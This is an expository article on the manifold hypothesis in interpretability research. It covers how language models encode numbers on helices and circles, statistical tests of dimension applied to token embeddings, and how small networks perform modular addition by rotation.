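# The manifold hypothesis and how language models represent numbers and arithmetic

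## What the manifold hypothesis says and how it applies to numbers inside a model

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional data, such as photographs or recorded speech, lies close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to explain why a program can learn from a modest number of examples when each consists of thousands of measurements. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have since applied it to the vectors inside a network. Numbers are the case they have studied most closely. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* that arithmetic suits this work because the intermediate quantities in a sum or product all have names: digits, carries, partial products and column sums. Researchers have reported circles, helices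 and straight lines in language models that add, compare and count.

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up. A short enough arc of a circle is almost a straight segment, and a small enough patch of a sphere is almost a piece of a plane. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because four branches meet at its crossing however closely one looks. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, whether it lies on a sheet of paper or in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because one angle is enough to locate a point on it. The surface of a sphere has dimension two (latitude and longitude). So does a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where one angle gives the position around the ring and another gives the position around the tube.

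*Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) notes that the line and the circle are the only two basic types of one-dimensional manifold. A helix has the intrinsic shape of a line because it never closes on itself. Its coils describe only how it sits in the surrounding space.

The hypothesis comes from methods for reducing the number of dimensions in a data set. The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most and keeps only the first few, which amounts to fitting a flat manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan note in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) that such methods work well when the data lies near a flat subspace and poorly when it lies near a curved surface. Nonlinear dimensionality reduction, also called manifold learning, handles curved surfaces. Local linear embedding pieces together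 small flat patches. Isomap, which Tenenbaum and colleagues introduced in 2000, estimates distances along the surface instead of straight through the surrounding space. Both methods assume that there is a low-dimensional surface to find, and *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) cites a 2005 report by Cayton for this assumption. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks learn useful descriptions of their inputs, treats the learned description as a set of coordinates on that surface.

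Real data often has this structure because of physical constraints. A camera that films one object from changing angles and under changing light produces images of many thousand pixels, yet a few quantities determine each image. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so plotting one against the other gives points near a diagonal line (*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, 2024). Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of three-by-three-pixel image patches, each a point in nine dimensions, which found that the patches lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface called the Klein bottle. The hypothesis fails when the variables are independent, as in television static. Whether it holds for a given data set is an empirical question. Researchers often use the word "manifold" loosely, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns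 that the set may have creases, or a different dimension in different places.

### Three claims under one name

In work on neural networks, "the manifold hypothesis" can refer to three claims. In the data version, a network's inputs, such as natural images or the texts people write, lie near a low-dimensional data manifold. In the layer version, the vectors a network computes at one layer, across all inputs, lie near a single low-dimensional manifold. In the concept version, the part of the network's vector that encodes one quantity, such as a number, a date or a colour, traces a curve or surface as the quantity changes value, and this curve or surface is called the concept manifold.

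*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) formalizes the concept version. A concept is a space of possible values, and a map φ assigns each value z a vector φ(z). If φ is continuous and never gives two values the same vector, its image is a manifold under mild conditions. An interval of values, such as the years from 1950 to 2020, becomes a curve. A circle of values, such as the days of the year, becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet. The image may bend through many more dimensions than the concept has.

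None of these claims implies another. For example, a concept manifold can exist without any matching structure in the input. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token is an index in a vocabulary, equivalent to a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The hundred vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 are all the same distance apart, so the input format doesn't place 27 nearer to 28 than to 93. If the model places the numbers in order along a curve, it learned that arrangement in training.

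Finding a manifold for one concept also doesn't show whether the layer version is true. Modell writes the network's vector as a sum, x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ), where each φ encodes one concept and η covers everything else in the input. If two concepts vary independently and each traces a circle in its own set of directions, together they fill a torus, which needs two coordinates. With fifty such concepts, each tracing a simple curve, the layer as a whole needs fifty coordinates, plus those of the remainder. Conversely, the layer version could be true without the numbers forming a manifold of their own. A layer could lie near a two-dimensional sheet whose coordinates track, say, language and topic, with the numbers scattered over it in no order or collapsed onto a single point.

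The data and layer versions are more closely connected, since a smooth function cannot turn a two-dimensional sheet into a three-dimensional solid. But it can make the sheet intersect itself, so that the result is no longer a manifold, and it can stretch small departures from the sheet until they are as large as the sheet. A network can also discard most of its input, and one that computed the same vector for every photograph would have a layer of dimension zero. Statistical tests mostly address the data and layer versions, while nearly all the work on arithmetic concerns the concept version.

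### What a model holds, and how researchers read it

The models discussed here are transformers, the standard design for language models. At each layer, a transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models of six to eight billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Llama 3.1 8B treats every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token, and GPT-J does the same from 0 to 361, so in both models a number like 27 has a single vector at each layer.

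The vector begins as the token embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer has acted. Every layer then adds to it. With h for the running vector at a token, a for the output of the attention part of a layer (which brings in information from earlier tokens) and m for the output of its feed-forward part (which works on one token at a time), the rule is

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + a + m.

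This running sum is the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it, a quantity that an early layer writes can stay available to later ones.

Researchers look for concepts in these vectors with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a concept, such as the value of a number, from the activation. They also use PCA to plot the vectors in two or three dimensions and to reduce their dimensions before fitting a shape. Neither method shows how the activations affect the model's behaviour, so researchers also use two kinds of intervention. In activation patching, the researcher stores an activation from one prompt, say 27 + 5, and inserts it while the model processes another, say 61 + 5. If the score of the answer 32 rises, the inserted vector carried information that the model uses. To test a proposed shape, the researcher can insert only the part of the activation that the shape accounts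 for. In ablation, the researcher deletes part of an activation, or replaces it with its average, and measures how much worse the output becomes.

### Straight directions and curved concepts

Until recently, researchers usually pictured each concept inside a language model as a straight direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, where king − man + woman comes out near queen. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) states this linear representation hypothesis in two parts. The first is that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's state is a sum of a few concepts at a time, drawn from a very large set. The set can contain more concepts than there are dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

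Curved concept manifolds conflict with the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not with the claim that features combine by addition and grow by scaling. Engels and colleagues found that days of the week and months of the year lie on circles. A circle fits inside a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a model can add a point on the weekday circle to its other representations just as it would add a direction. Chris Olah separated the same two claims in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and regarded additivity as much more important. Most interpretability methods would still work if features were not one-dimensional, but he wrote that many questions would reopen if features were not additive.

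Although a circle can be described by two directions, a cosine and a sine, Engels and colleagues' definition treats it as a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a pair that might separate in this way. The coordinates of a weekday do not separate, because on a circle the cosine fixes the sine up to its sign, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. The two directions define only the plane containing the circle, while the curve identifies which points in that plane the model occupies. For example, the centre of the weekday circle lies in the plane but corresponds to no day.

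Curvature also changes what later layers can compute. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes through linear operations, and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers this as a reason for concepts to bend into extra dimensions. If the numbers sat on a straight line, a linear readout could return only a multiple of n plus a constant, so it could not return whether n is even. Adding a coordinate that equals +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones lets a linear readout return parity too, but makes the curve zigzag. Modell and colleagues make the argument with polynomials. For a linear readout to return any polynomial in the value, up to some degree, the curve has to wind through a number of dimensions that grows with the degree. They present their explanation for the curvature as a working hypothesis, and it seems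 plausible.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the word "linear" covers a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A probe that reads n from an activation is a different kind of object from a vector that shifts the model from 27 to 28 when added to the activation, although a computer stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers. A successful probe therefore does not establish that such a vector exists. Their analysis also applies to curved shapes. An invertible linear change of coordinates keeps a plane a plane but can turn a circle into an ellipse, so whether a model has a "true" circle depends on how we choose to measure distance. Most claims about the shapes of number representations allow for some squashing.

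### The number 27

The circles that researchers report for numbers are described by Fourier features. A Fourier feature of period T is the pair of coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which places the number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × n/T. The positions repeat each time n increases by T.

On a circle of period 10, the number 27 makes 2.7 turns. The two full turns bring it back to the start, and the remaining 0.7 of a turn leaves it at 252 degrees. Every other number that ends in 7, such as 37, lands at the same angle, so the position on this circle depends only on the last digit. A circle of period 100 separates 27 from 37, placing them at 97.2 and 133.2 degrees, and so does a straight coordinate that grows with n.

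| Number | Straight coordinate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |
| 28 | 28 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 100.8° |
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 127 | 127 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |

The circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point, but it puts 27 and 28 only 3.6 degrees apart, so noise in the activations can make them hard to tell apart. The circle of period 10 puts them 36 degrees apart, and the circle of period 2 puts them on opposite sides. Short periods therefore help distinguish nearby numbers, while long periods or a straight coordinate give rough size. Only the straight coordinate separates 27 from 127, because the two numbers share the same point on all three circles.

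A number helix joins these parts. In the version that Kantamneni and Tegmark reported for their three models, the activation for the number n is, up to a constant offset,

h(n) ≈ c·n + Σ [ a_T·cos(2πn/T) + b_T·sin(2πn/T) ], summed over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Here c and each a_T and b_T are vectors with as many entries as the residual stream, and the researcher estimates them by linear regression. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, a spring shape that makes one turn each time n increases by T. With four periods, it has nine terms (one straight, four cosines, four sines), although the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. The curve occupies at most nine of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and its intrinsic dimension is one because n alone determines a point on it. If a_T and b_T differ in length or are not at right angles, the corresponding circle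 becomes an ellipse. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J the fitted vectors for the periodic terms are mostly at right angles to one another and are longer for longer periods.

The fit covers the numbers 0 to 99. Over a longer range, GPT-J's number vectors show a sharp break at 100 along the direction in which they vary most, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The table's row for 127 is calculated from the formula, so it may not match how GPT-J represents that number.

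### When the claim has content

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve. Even if we randomly shuffle a model's hundred activations for the numbers 0 to 99, we can fit each coordinate exactly with a polynomial of degree at most 99, and together these polynomials define a smooth curve through the shuffled points. Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019), in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold*, state that infinitely many manifolds pass through any finite cloud of points. The claim that numbers lie on a manifold is therefore trivially true unless it restricts which manifolds count.

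The hypothesis is harder to apply to whole numbers because they are separate values. Modell and colleagues assume a continuous one-to-one match between a concept's values and its vectors, and they note that a concept with m separate values therefore maps to m separate points. Under this assumption, the integers from 0 to 99 form a hundred points, not a curve. Describing them as a curve adds the claim that the points are samples from something continuous, where 27.5 has a place between 27 and 28. Olah suggested a similar kind of evidence for weekdays. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would support the view that the feature is continuous.

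Mathematicians restrict the candidate manifolds by setting limits in advance. Fefferman and colleagues fix the dimension, a maximum volume (for a curve, its length) and a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique closest point on it. A circle of radius 3 has reach 3, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A curve that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach. A curve through a hundred shuffled points has to be very long or very contorted, so the limits on length and reach rule it out.

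Interpretability researchers more often restrict the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark first reduce the activations to 100 dimensions, so 100 numbers give 10,000 coordinates to explain. Their nine-term helix has only 900 coefficients, so a close fit is informative, though how informative depends on how well another formula of similar size would fit. Kumar and colleagues compare each named shape with a cubic polynomial, a smooth trend with no periodic part. They accept the shape only if it makes the data roughly 150 times more probable than the cubic does, on a measure that penalises flexibility not needed to fit the data.

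A representation must also keep neighbours together. Modell and colleagues checked this for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2-small, an early language model. They linked each year's vector to its ten nearest neighbours, measured distance from 1900 along the links, and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank correlation was above 0.99, which is strong evidence that the years lie in order along a curve but little evidence of how the curve bends. The check must be adapted for some shapes, because the proposed shape determines which numbers should be close. On a circle of period 10, for example, 27 is closer to 37 than to 28.

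A curve that captures real structure should also predict values that were not used to fit it. One can fit the helix to every number except 27, then check whether the activation for 27 falls where the formula predicts. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that splitting the numbers into training and test sets made no meaningful difference to their results. When they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, patching the fit into the model had no causal effect on its answer. This addresses the worry about shuffled points, because a formula flexible enough to fit any order would still have had an effect.

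Interventions are the strictest test of a proposed shape, because the shape has to predict what the model will do. They are also necessary when the curve is flexible by design. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits cubic splines (smooth curves made of short joined pieces) through the average activation for each value of a concept. These curves run close to the averages by construction, so a close fit isn't evidence for the shape. The paper's evidence comes from comparing distances along the curve with changes in the model's output. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a toy example of a positive result. Goodfire trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley and found that the car's position traced a curve in the network's activations. Moving an activation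 along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled frames or made the car jump.

The same reasoning applies to numbers such as 27 and 32, which sit opposite each other on the circle of period 10. A path from 27 to 32 around the circle passes the last digits 8, 9, 0 and 1, while a straight path crosses the centre, where no digit lies. If the model computes with the circle, the two paths should affect its answers differently.

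Even a successful intervention of this kind would not show whether the circle represents the whole number or only its last digit. A position on the circle of period 10 depends only on the last digit, so a circle fitted to whole numbers such as 27 is equally a circle for their last digits. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat four findings as separate: that a probe can decode the concept, that the activations form a given shape, that the shape represents that concept rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it.

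## Statistical tests on datasets and token embeddings

Fefferman and colleagues' formal test requires five settings in advance. Three are limits on the manifold's dimension (d), volume (V) and reach (τ), which rule out very long or sharply bent manifolds. The other two are the largest allowed mean squared distance between the data and the manifold (ε) and the acceptable probability of a wrong answer (δ).

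The algorithm takes independent draws from a data distribution that fits inside a ball of radius 1, and it returns one of two answers:

- Some d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C lies within a mean squared distance Cε of the data.
- No d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ lies within a mean squared distance ε/C of the data.

C is a constant that depends only on d. In borderline cases both statements are true, and either answer is then correct.

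The number of draws the algorithm needs does not depend on how many dimensions surround the manifold. It is of the order of

n = [N_p·ln⁴(N_p/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where N_p = V·[1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)].

Even in an undemanding case, the test requires about 53 billion samples. This is the value of n for a curve of length at most 10 and reach at least 0.1, with ε = 0.01 and N_p about 416, if we set the unstated constant to 1. GPT-2's whole vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The number of arithmetic operations is also exponential in n. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) adds that the paper that introduced the test omits the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test in practice. The original paper proves that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but researchers have to use other methods to test it on real data.

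Choosing V and τ is also difficult. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, note that researchers can rarely observe volume or reach in realistic data. They therefore used images whose structure they controlled. One set shows a square, an ellipse or a heart on a 64 × 64 pixel grid. The size, orientation and two position coordinates vary, so the images of each shape form a four-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space. By sampling these four factors densely, they could calculate curvature, reach and volume from the differences between neighbouring images. Researchers cannot sample whole-number tokens this way, because a vocabulary has no token between 27 and 28.

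### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of their data and do not run a formal test. A common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues set out in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each of N points, one finds the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The estimate is

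d = N / Σ ln μ, summed over all N points.

The formula follows from how volume grows with radius. If points fall at random with constant density around a given point, exactly one lies closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with a radius μ times smaller has 1/μ^d of the volume, so the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d), and its natural logarithm averages 1/d. This result doesn't depend on the density, which can therefore vary between regions as long as it is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour.

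*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) proposes a newer estimator and also gives a shortcut for TwoNN, d = ln 2 / ln μ, where μ is the median ratio of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbor to the distance to its nearest. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, and 1.035 in twenty dimensions, so for high-dimensional data the estimate depends on tiny differences between almost equal distances.

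TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses the shortest distances between points, and at those distances noise spreads points in every direction. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more distant neighbours. The resulting estimators tolerate noise better and show how the estimated dimension changes with distance. If the estimate changes a lot, a single manifold is probably a poor description of the data.

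TwoNN also returns a number for any data set, whether or not a manifold is present, and it can fail badly on numbers because it assumes that points are placed randomly. The integers from 0 to 99, evenly spaced along a straight line, violate that assumption. Every integer except the first and last has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so its ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. The two end points each have a ratio of 2. The formula therefore gives 100 / (2 ln 2), or about 72 dimensions, for points on a line.

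### Images and the layers of a network

A manifold's dimension determines how much data a learner needs. Koulakis and Seibold cite a 2012 result by Genovese and colleagues, who showed that the best achievable error in fitting a d-dimensional manifold to n noisy points shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the error takes about three times as much data for a curve and about two thousand times as much for a twenty-dimensional manifold.

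In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope and colleagues tested how the dimension of image data is related to learning. They first checked their dimension estimates on images from generative adversarial networks, which turn a short vector of random numbers into an image. The intrinsic dimension of these images cannot exceed the length of the vector, which gave the researchers an upper bound to check their estimates against. They then trained classifiers on real and synthetic images. The number of examples a classifier needed closely followed the intrinsic dimension, while the dimension of the surrounding space had little effect.

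A data set may not have a single dimension throughout. *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis and its Implications for Deep Generative Modelling* (Brown et al., 2023) found that a union of manifolds with different dimensions fits images better than a single manifold. This seems natural because pictures of a plain ball can vary in fewer ways than pictures of a dog, and few photographs show anything halfway between the two. A vocabulary could have the same structure, with numbers along a curve and other words spread over many more dimensions.

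Researchers have applied the same estimators to the vectors inside networks, which bears on the layer version of the hypothesis. *Twins* (2026) estimates that the features of SigLIP, an image encoder, have about 15 dimensions out of 768. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reviews earlier work on how the dimension changes from layer to layer. Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that it rises and then falls in image classifiers, and Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar pattern in image transformers and protein language models in 2023.

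Mabrok found the same rise and fall in six language models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 activations per layer from Wikipedia text. With the token embeddings excluded, the TwoNN estimate of dimension peaked between 19.2 and 22.1 in all six models, although their vectors have between 768 and 2,048 entries. A second nearest-neighbour estimator gave peaks up to 39 per cent higher on the same activations. The sample is also small for estimating about 20 dimensions, since a grid with two points along each of 20 axes has over a million points. Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low when data is this sparse, so the agreement among the six models may partly reflect their equal sample sizes.

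*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports 20 to 25 dimensions for the final-layer activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as the models worked through problems in law, science, code and mathematics. In mathematics, a flat subspace needed 501 dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation. A strongly curved surface would produce a gap like this, but 501 may be a ceiling in the calculation, because the same figure appears for both models in mathematics and for the smaller model in law.

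### Counting neighbours among token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues devised a test that an ordinary computer can run, and applied it to token embeddings. For each token, they count how many tokens lie within a distance r of it and plot the count against r on logarithmic axes. If the tokens are a random sample from a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows as r^d, so doubling r doubles the count on a curve (d = 1) and quadruples it on a surface (d = 2). The plot is then a straight line with slope d. Around the token # in GPT-2, for example, the plot is straight with a slope of about 53.

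Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly as the radius grows. They also test a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle, a space in which every point of a base carries a copy of the same fibre. For example, a narrow strip of paper has its length as the base and its width as the fibre. A circle smaller than the width covers an area proportional to r², while a much larger circle covers an area proportional to r, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. They prove that the slope in a fibre bundle can only fall as the radius grows, so they reject this hypothesis where the slope rises significantly. They test for a rise separately at smaller and larger radii.

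The test gives each token a p-value, the probability of a slope change at least as large as the one observed if the hypothesis were true. Robinson and colleagues reject the hypothesis for a token when its p-value is below 0.001. They applied the test to GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics. The table shows their results and the number of rejections expected by chance, one per thousand tokens.

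| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Expected by chance | Fibre bundle rejections (smaller / larger radius) | Median slope (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The rejection counts are close to what chance would produce. Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing, but they do not explain the correction. If it covers the whole vocabulary, even one rejection is meaningful; otherwise, most of the rejections could be false alarms. In that case, a standard correction, which divides a 5 per cent error rate by the number of tokens, would leave seven rejected tokens across the four models, with at least one in each. Either way, each vocabulary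 contains at least one irregular token, provided the test calculates very small p-values accurately. The abstract's statement that the null hypothesis is "frequently rejected" is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one token in a thousand. Robinson and colleagues stress that failure to reject is uninformative, so the test does not show that the embeddings are smooth around the remaining tokens.

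A rejection can also have several causes. The theory applies only at radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a rejected token may lie on a smooth but tightly curved part of a manifold. Uneven density could also cause a rejection, because a radius large enough to contain many tokens may extend from a sparse region into a dense one, and the slope would then rise even if all the tokens lay on a flat sheet. The theorem describes how the count grows only at very small radii, where density hardly varies.

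Robinson and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities arise because tokens have multiple meanings. The tokens that violate the fibre bundle hypothesis include "monitor" and "affect", which can each be a noun or a verb. This is weak evidence, because many ordinary English words also have several meanings and the test did not reject them.

They also argue that the slope varies greatly from token to token. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, yet a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have a small-radius slope of 20 or less and another quarter have a slope of 531 or more. This spread is stronger evidence against a single manifold than the rejections are, although a union of manifolds could produce it. The individual values are less reliable. Llemma's median of 4,096 equals the number of entries in its vectors. At that slope, increasing the radius by a quarter of one per cent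 would raise the count from one token to the entire vocabulary. Llemma's tokens are therefore probably almost equally far apart, which makes their dimension very hard to measure.

### Whether context removes the irregularities

A language model combines each token with the tokens before it, so its later activations could be smoother than its embeddings. Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not necessarily remove the irregularities in the embeddings. They treat the tokens as a sample from a continuous space T, and a prompt of w tokens as a point in the product space T^w, with one copy of T for each position. By their lemma, if X and X × Y are both manifolds, Y must be one too. So if T is not a manifold, the spaces for prompts of w − 1 tokens and of w tokens cannot both be manifolds.

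The lemma is stated for any topological space Y, but it does not hold for all of them. R. H. Bing's "dogbone space" is not a manifold, yet its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold for smooth manifolds inside ordinary space, which is the relevant case here, so the error matters little. A more important limitation is that T^w describes the prompt before the model has processed it.

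Their second theorem concerns the model's output. Let d be the dimension of a smooth manifold that contains T, ℓ the number of entries in each vector, and m the number of output tokens an observer collects. If 2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w, then for a generic transformer the m outputs together contain a topological copy of T^w, including its singularities (points where it is not a manifold). "Generic" means that exceptions are vanishingly rare among all possible transformers.

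Whether a model meets these conditions depends on the dimension used. With the median dimensions at smaller radii, the theorem requires 97 output tokens for Mistral and 217 for Pythia, well within their context windows of 4,096. It requires 1,038 for GPT-2, whose window is 1,024, and 8,193 for Llemma, whose window is 4,096, so it does not apply to either. With the median dimensions at larger radii, it applies to all four models.

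Mabrok accepts that the embeddings are irregular but proposes that activations from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth manifold created by the model's processing. The evidence is the low estimated dimension and an estimate of curvature, for which Mabrok fitted flat planes to small neighbourhoods of activations and found that only about one part in 100,000 of the variation lay outside them. Neither result tests smoothness, because TwoNN also gives a dimension estimate for irregular data, and a plane fits any neighbourhood perfectly once the plane has as many dimensions as there are neighbours. Mabrok recommends comparing dimension estimates at several scales to detect failures of the hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues did something similar for embeddings, but Mabrok did not run their test on the activations.

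Mabrok's framework also conflicts with its own conclusion by assuming that each layer is a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from one layer's manifold to the next. Such a map preserves dimension and cannot make an irregular space smooth. If the assumption were true, the irregularities in the embeddings would persist, and the dimension could not rise and fall as Mabrok measured. To remove a singularity, a layer would have to merge distinct points and so discard information.

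Irregular embeddings and smooth activations are compatible under Robinson and colleagues' theorem, though nobody has yet shown that the activations are smooth. The theorem covers only generic transformers, and training might produce one of the rare exceptions. It also concerns many outputs taken together, while Mabrok measured activations one at a time. Even if T had only five dimensions, the space of 1,000-token prompts would have 5,000, so a single vector with 4,096 entries could not hold a full copy of it. A topological copy also need not preserve curvature. It can straighten a sharp corner, so an irregularity that consists only of a tight bend could disappear.

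### Number tokens among the rejections

Robinson and colleagues list three numbers among their irregular tokens: 1990, 198 and 120. All three come from Pythia-6.9B and violate only the manifold hypothesis. Their p-values run from about 0.000002 to 0.0005, and none would remain significant after the standard correction described above. 1990 can be a year as well as a quantity, and 198 can begin any year of the 1980s, but three tokens are too few to support an explanation. None of the lists includes a number from 0 to 99, the range in which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to Pythia-6.9B's activations, but the absence of a rejection does not show that the embeddings of these numbers are regular.

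Even a clear rejection at 120 would not rule out a smooth curve of numbers, because the test counts every token within the radius. If the number tokens lay exactly on such a curve, a small ball around 120 might contain only 119, 121 and a few other numbers, so the count would grow in proportion to the radius. A larger ball might also include years, units of measurement and ordinary words, and the slope would rise. The test would then detect an irregularity in the vocabulary around 120, not in the curve of numbers.

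The test also doesn't depend on which token each vector belongs to. If we shuffled the vectors among the number tokens, swapping those for 27 and 93, for example, every count would stay the same, although the numbers would no longer be in order. The test also doesn't separate the directions that encode a number's value from the rest. A helix with nine terms occupies at most nine of Pythia's 4,096 dimensions, and distances in the full space may depend mostly on the other dimensions. Researchers who have found curves for number tokens selected the numbers first and then looked for directions along which the vectors vary with the number's value.

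## Small networks trained on modular addition

Small networks trained only on modular addition provide the clearest evidence that a network can arrange numbers on a circle and use that arrangement to compute. The sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Modular addition suits this research because the numbers 0 to n − 1 form a cycle, in which 0 follows n − 1, so there is good reason to look for a circle in the network's representations. Researchers can inspect every weight of a small network and check its answers for all n² input pairs (12,769 for n = 113). The input tokens are arbitrary, as in a language model, so any circle must come from training.

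### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

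Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. Its embeddings place each number on several circles. On the circle of frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × kn/113, so the circle's period is 113/k. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), with periods between about 2.2 and 8.1. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers all have different angles on each circle, and their order differs from circle to circle. A number's position on any one circle therefore identifies it, unlike on the circle of period 10 for ordinary numbers, where 27 and 37 share a point.

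To add two numbers on a circle, the network has to add their angles, but it holds only the cosine and sine of each angle. The rule for combining them follows from rotation. Turning the plane through an angle y moves the point (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). The point at angle x is cos x times the first point plus sin x times the second, so the turn moves it to

cos x·(cos y, sin y) + sin x·(−sin y, cos y).

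The turned point lies at angle x + y, so its coordinates are also cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). Setting w = 2πk/113, x = wa and y = wb gives

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The attention and feed-forward parts of the network compute these two quantities. The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest score. For one circle, the score is

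cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this last step is linear. The score is 1 for the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. It is lower for every other answer.

With a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap, because a wrong answer that lies close to the right one on one circle usually lies far from it on another. If the network's five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. Their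 formula requires six random frequencies modulo 113, and thirteen modulo one million, for the right answer to beat every wrong one by at least 0.1 per frequency with 90 per cent probability.

A weighted sum of these cosines at the five frequencies explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network. Their interventions also showed that the network depends on the circles. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (a measure of error) substantially, while removing nearly all the other components lowered it by 70 per cent. Ten directions in the feed-forward activations carry the five cosines and five sines. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

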